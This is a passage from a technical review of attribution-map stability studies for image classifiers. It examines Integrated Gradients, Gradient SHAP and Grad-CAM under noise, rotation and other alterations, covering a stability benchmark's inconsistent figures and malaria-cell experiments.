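Their results fit this explanation. Suppose each Gradient SHAP map is the exact map plus random error that is independent between runs. The correlation between the maps of a picture and its altered copy is then the correlation between the exact maps multiplied by the correlation between two runs on the same picture. This holds only roughly for rank correlations. Dividing Gradient SHAP's correlation by IG's gives 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.72 on CIFAR-10 and 0.70 on COCO. If sampling error explains the whole gap, two runs of Gradient SHAP on one unaltered photograph should have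 a rank correlation of about 0.7, which would be easy to check.

The suite seems to have used many more draws than Captum's default of five, since Gradient SHAP took about 48 hours on a graphics processor, while IG and Grad-CAM together took less than 30. The error could still be noticeable because estimates from randomly placed draws converge slowly.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) address this kind of error in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. They treat each pixel's score as a distribution rather than a single number, and find how far down the pixel ranking remains reliable. For Gradient SHAP, this test should come before comparing top-100 lists. If only the first 20 places are reproducible on the same photograph, a change in the other 80 isn't evidence that the alteration mattered.

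A background set of training photographs could change the comparison in either direction. In the earlier example of $f = x_1 + x_2$, both maps changed by the same amount, but expected gradients looked more stable. Brightening the image $(0.6, 0.4)$ by the suite's factor of 1.5 makes them look less stable. With a black baseline, the scores rise from $(0.6, 0.4)$ to $(0.9, 0.6)$. Neither the ranking nor the map rescaled to run from 0 to 1 changes, so all three measures show perfect stability. If the background images average $(0.5, 0.25)$, the scores change from $(0.1, 0.15)$ to $(0.4, 0.35)$, and the ranking of the two pixels reverses.

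### Rotated pictures and rotated maps

An attribution map that correctly follows a rotated photograph scores badly unless someone first rotates the map back and excludes the corners that the rotation cut off. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's paper does not describe such a step. Gajjar's project page for the suite, *FASS.app*, lists a step that aligns "perturbed and original inputs" but does not explain how.

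The difference can be large. Rotating the four-pixel map A from the earlier example a quarter turn clockwise moves its highest score from the top left to the top right and its second highest from the top right to the bottom right. The rank correlation between the map and its rotated copy is 0, even though the scores moved exactly with the image.

The suite's results hint that the maps were not realigned. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar break down the stability scores by alteration in their supplement, and the table below averages them over the four networks. It leaves out shifting, brightness and JPEG compression because almost no image pairs with those alterations passed the filter.

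| Data set and alteration | Pairs with the same class | IG | Gradient SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, noise | 71% | 0.666 | 0.585 |
| ImageNet, rotation | 55% | 0.479 | 0.477 |
| COCO, noise | 76% | 0.636 | 0.567 |
| COCO, rotation | 58% | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 20% | 0.418 | 0.420 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation | 35% | 0.441 | 0.442 |

Under rotation, the methods are practically tied on every data set. This would happen if the maps were compared without being aligned, because their correlation would then be near 0. Sampling error reduces a correlation in proportion to its size, so it could lower one near 0 only slightly. Aligned maps that really differ would give the same result, so the tie doesn't show whether the maps were misaligned.

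Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that tests that use only noise overestimate how robust attribution maps are, because rotation changes the maps more than noise does. That may be true, but the conclusion depends on whether they realigned the maps before comparing them.

### Too few pairs and conflicting averages

For every network, less than 0.1% of the shifted, brightened or compressed ImageNet pictures kept their predicted class. Even 0.1% of all 70,000 pictures would be only 70 pairs. The supplement gives these scores the same weight as those for noise and rotation when it averages over alterations, so three-fifths of the ImageNet average comes from very few pictures. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mark these conditions and advise caution.

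The low retention is hard to believe. A photograph saved at JPEG quality 40 has visible blocks but is easy to recognise, and ImageNet's own pictures are JPEGs. The paper attributes the low retention to these blocks, the overexposed pixels in brightened pictures and the empty borders in shifted ones. But rotation normally leaves empty corners too, and more than half of the rotated ImageNet pictures kept their class. A mistake in preparing the altered pictures, such as feeding them to the network on the wrong brightness scale, seems a likelier cause. The paper's warning that up to 99% of pairs involve a changed prediction depends on these conditions, so it may not apply to other experiments, though the filter is still a sensible precaution.

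The paper also reports that 63.3% of ImageNet pairs and 11.5% of CIFAR-10 pairs kept their class. These averages appear to cover different sets of alterations. Based on the supplement, the ImageNet figure matches the mean for noise and rotation alone, while the CIFAR-10 figure is close to the mean for all five alterations. Over all five, about 25% of ImageNet pairs kept their class, so the difference between the data sets is much smaller than reported.

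The stability scores conflict as well. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the paper reports an average of 0.722 across four networks, but the lowest-scoring network has 0.790, so 0.722 can't be a simple average. The supplement's ImageNet scores average 0.530 for IG and 0.497 for Gradient SHAP, while the paper reports 0.457 and 0.429. On a web page about the paper, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar give overall means of 0.509 and 0.479, which match the supplement.

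IG is slightly ahead of Gradient SHAP in all of these versions, so its average lead seems reliable. The separate SSIM, correlation and overlap figures are less reliable because they come from the table that disagrees with the supplement. This disagreement also weakens the estimate that two runs of Gradient SHAP would correlate at about 0.7.

### Pictures from other data sets

CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, and the suite enlarges them sevenfold to fit networks trained on sharp photographs. The enlarged images are blurry and unlike the training data even without added noise. The suite can therefore test whether attribution maps for out-of-domain images are more easily disturbed, although it never compares maps for CIFAR-10 images with maps for ImageNet images.

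In the paper's table, IG is more stable on CIFAR-10 (0.540) than on ImageNet (0.457), but the supplement reports the reverse under noise (0.418 on CIFAR-10 and 0.666 on ImageNet). The supplement's scores are more useful here because they compare the same alteration, and enough pairs passed the filter on both data sets. They suggest that maps for out-of-domain images are much less stable under noise for both methods.

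However, the networks may be partly responsible for this. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar did not train them further for CIFAR-10 or COCO. The output layer for COCO appears to be untrained, and the same may be true for CIFAR-10. An output layer with random weights mixes the network's features arbitrarily, so its top class is meaningless. A map can still show which pixels affect that output, but its stability would then be weak evidence about explanations of a working classifier on new pictures. COCO photographs also often contain several objects, so even a trained network would have no single correct class to keep.

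### Networks and methods together

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that stability depends mainly on the attribution method and that users gain more from changing the method than the network. Elangovan and Ting take a different view in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, arguing that researchers should either check a claim about stability across several methods or explicitly limit it to one.

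The results in the suite's supplement support Elangovan and Ting's findings. When noise is added to ImageNet pictures, IG's maps are most stable on the transformer, at 0.768, and least stable on ConvNeXt-Tiny, at 0.613. That difference is nearly twice the average gap between IG and Gradient SHAP under the same noise. For Grad-CAM, the transformer is the least stable of the four networks, at 0.822, and DenseNet-121 the most stable, at 0.915. Calling one network's explanations more stable is therefore misleading unless the method is named. The conclusion that method matters most depends largely on including Grad-CAM, which differs from the other methods far more than IG and Gradient SHAP differ from each other.

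The filter also keeps different pictures for different networks. Only 36% of rotated ImageNet pictures kept their predicted class on the transformer, compared with 68% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, so the transformer's rotation score may come from easier pictures.

Changing how a method combines gradients can also affect how stable its maps are. The supplementary plots in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* compare the proposed variant with other methods on six networks. On each stability measure, the middle half of the variant's results does not overlap with that of any other method. Two of these, maximum sensitivity and the local Lipschitz constant, measure how strongly a map reacts to small changes in an image. The variant's strong results on these two suggest that it may handle slight noise well, but they may not carry over to fog or to slides from a new hospital.

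### Malaria cells under noise and blur

Networks trained for the task avoid the output-layer problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) trained four networks to tell infected from uninfected blood cells, with accuracies of about 96%. They then added random noise, turned some pixels black or white, or blurred the images, each at six strengths. Their explanation methods included IG and the SHAP library's GradientExplainer. They do not state the baseline for IG or the background set for GradientExplainer.

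The test used 100 cells that the networks had classified correctly. With random noise of standard deviation 0.10, accuracy ranged from 90% to 98%. At 0.50, it fell to between 51% and 73%; guessing would give 50%. The strongest blur reduced accuracy far less, to between 83% and 91%.

Kanamugire and Djoumessi measured stability as the rank correlation between the maps for clean and corrupted cell images. They conclude that no method was robust, and that the maps deteriorated at noise levels plausible in a clinic while predictions often stayed accurate. They discuss numerical results only for Grad-CAM, whose correlation stayed above 0.9 under mild corruption and fell as the corruption grew. The results for IG and GradientExplainer appear only in plots, so the study gives no numerical comparison between the two.

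A changed prediction distorts such comparisons most when there are only two classes. The two probabilities sum to 1, so the IG maps for "infected" and "uninfected" are negatives of each other. If a study always computes IG for the predicted class and noise flips the prediction, a rank correlation that would have been 1 becomes −1.

Kanamugire and Djoumessi compared IG and GradientExplainer directly on clean images. They scaled both maps to between 0 and 1, subtracted one from the other, and marked every pixel where the absolute difference exceeded the mean by more than one standard deviation. The marked pixels were scattered over the cell like random speckle, whereas for Grad-CAM and the related Score-CAM they formed coherent regions.

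If sampling error caused much of the difference between IG and GradientExplainer, we would expect speckle, but gradients that vary sharply between neighbouring pixels could also produce it. The test shows where the two maps differ but not by how much, because its threshold adapts to each pair. Halving every difference would also halve the threshold, so the test would mark the same pixels.

Pixel-by-pixel measures also penalise such fine-grained maps when the highest scores move by only a pixel or two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, proposes a measure that compares local neighbourhoods instead. They tested ten attribution methods on three medical data sets and eight networks under speckle noise, JPEG compression and reduced contrast. Maps were often unstable even when the change to the image was imperceptible.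 No method was best throughout, since some kept the same regions while others better preserved the values of individual pixels.

Repetto and colleagues also searched for the most damaging changes. Their program adjusts a picture in small steps to lower the scores of its most important pixels, while keeping the prediction the same and limiting the change to any one pixel. In these tests, a clear group of robust methods did emerge. A method's resistance to ordinary noise therefore poorly predicts its resistance to deliberate manipulation.

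The malaria images come from one institution with standardised staining and contain only one species of parasite. Kanamugire and Djoumessi acknowledge that conditions vary more in clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, and call for tests on images collected there.

### Map change as a warning

There is only weak evidence that a large change in the map for an image unlike the training data can warn that the network is about to fail. The stability suite kept only pairs with the same predicted class, and the IG maps still changed a great deal. A warning based on map change would therefore often appear when the prediction had not changed. It could also miss a failure. In Palepu and Beam's report-matching network, added symbols caused errors but hardly changed the maps.

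A clinic also has no clean original to compare a noisy picture with. It could compare the new picture's map with maps for training pictures, but the maps for two ordinary training pictures already differ because their objects differ in shape and position. A low overlap between maps for new and familiar pictures means little unless maps for unrelated familiar pictures overlap more. The overlap also depends on the share of pixels compared. Two random selections of a quarter of the pixels overlap by about 0.14 on average, so an overlap of that size need not reflect any similarity between the maps.

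Another option is to add a little noise to the new image and see how much its attribution map changes. The suite's supplement offers some support for this, since noise changed the IG maps much more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. But the noise also changed more predictions on CIFAR-10, where only 20% of noisy images kept their predicted class, compared with 71% on ImageNet. Checking whether the prediction changes would therefore have given the same warning without a map.

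Kanamugire and Djoumessi advise against using attribution maps as a second safeguard when images are poor. They recommend sending a case to a person when the network's confidence is low or the image is visibly corrupted. They argue that confidence falls before accuracy does, and some of their results support this. With 5% of pixels turned black or white, EfficientNet-B0 still classified every cell correctly, but its average confidence dropped from 0.965 to 0.870.

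Under the strongest random noise, however, the transformer was right only 57% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.826. The paper defines confidence as the probability of the true class, but this figure is probably the probability of the predicted class. With two classes, the true class has a probability below 0.5 whenever the transformer is wrong, so its average probability could not exceed 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.5, or 0.785. If the figure does refer to the predicted class, the transformer was often confident when it was wrong, and flagging low-confidence predictions would have missed many of its errors.

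Map change could still be useful in such cases if it caught errors that confidence and a simple image-quality check miss. For Grad-CAM, Kanamugire and Djoumessi report that stability closely followed confidence, which suggests that map change would add little. Neither their study nor the stability suite tests whether changes in IG or Gradient SHAP maps predict errors better than confidence and image quality, which take less computation to measure.
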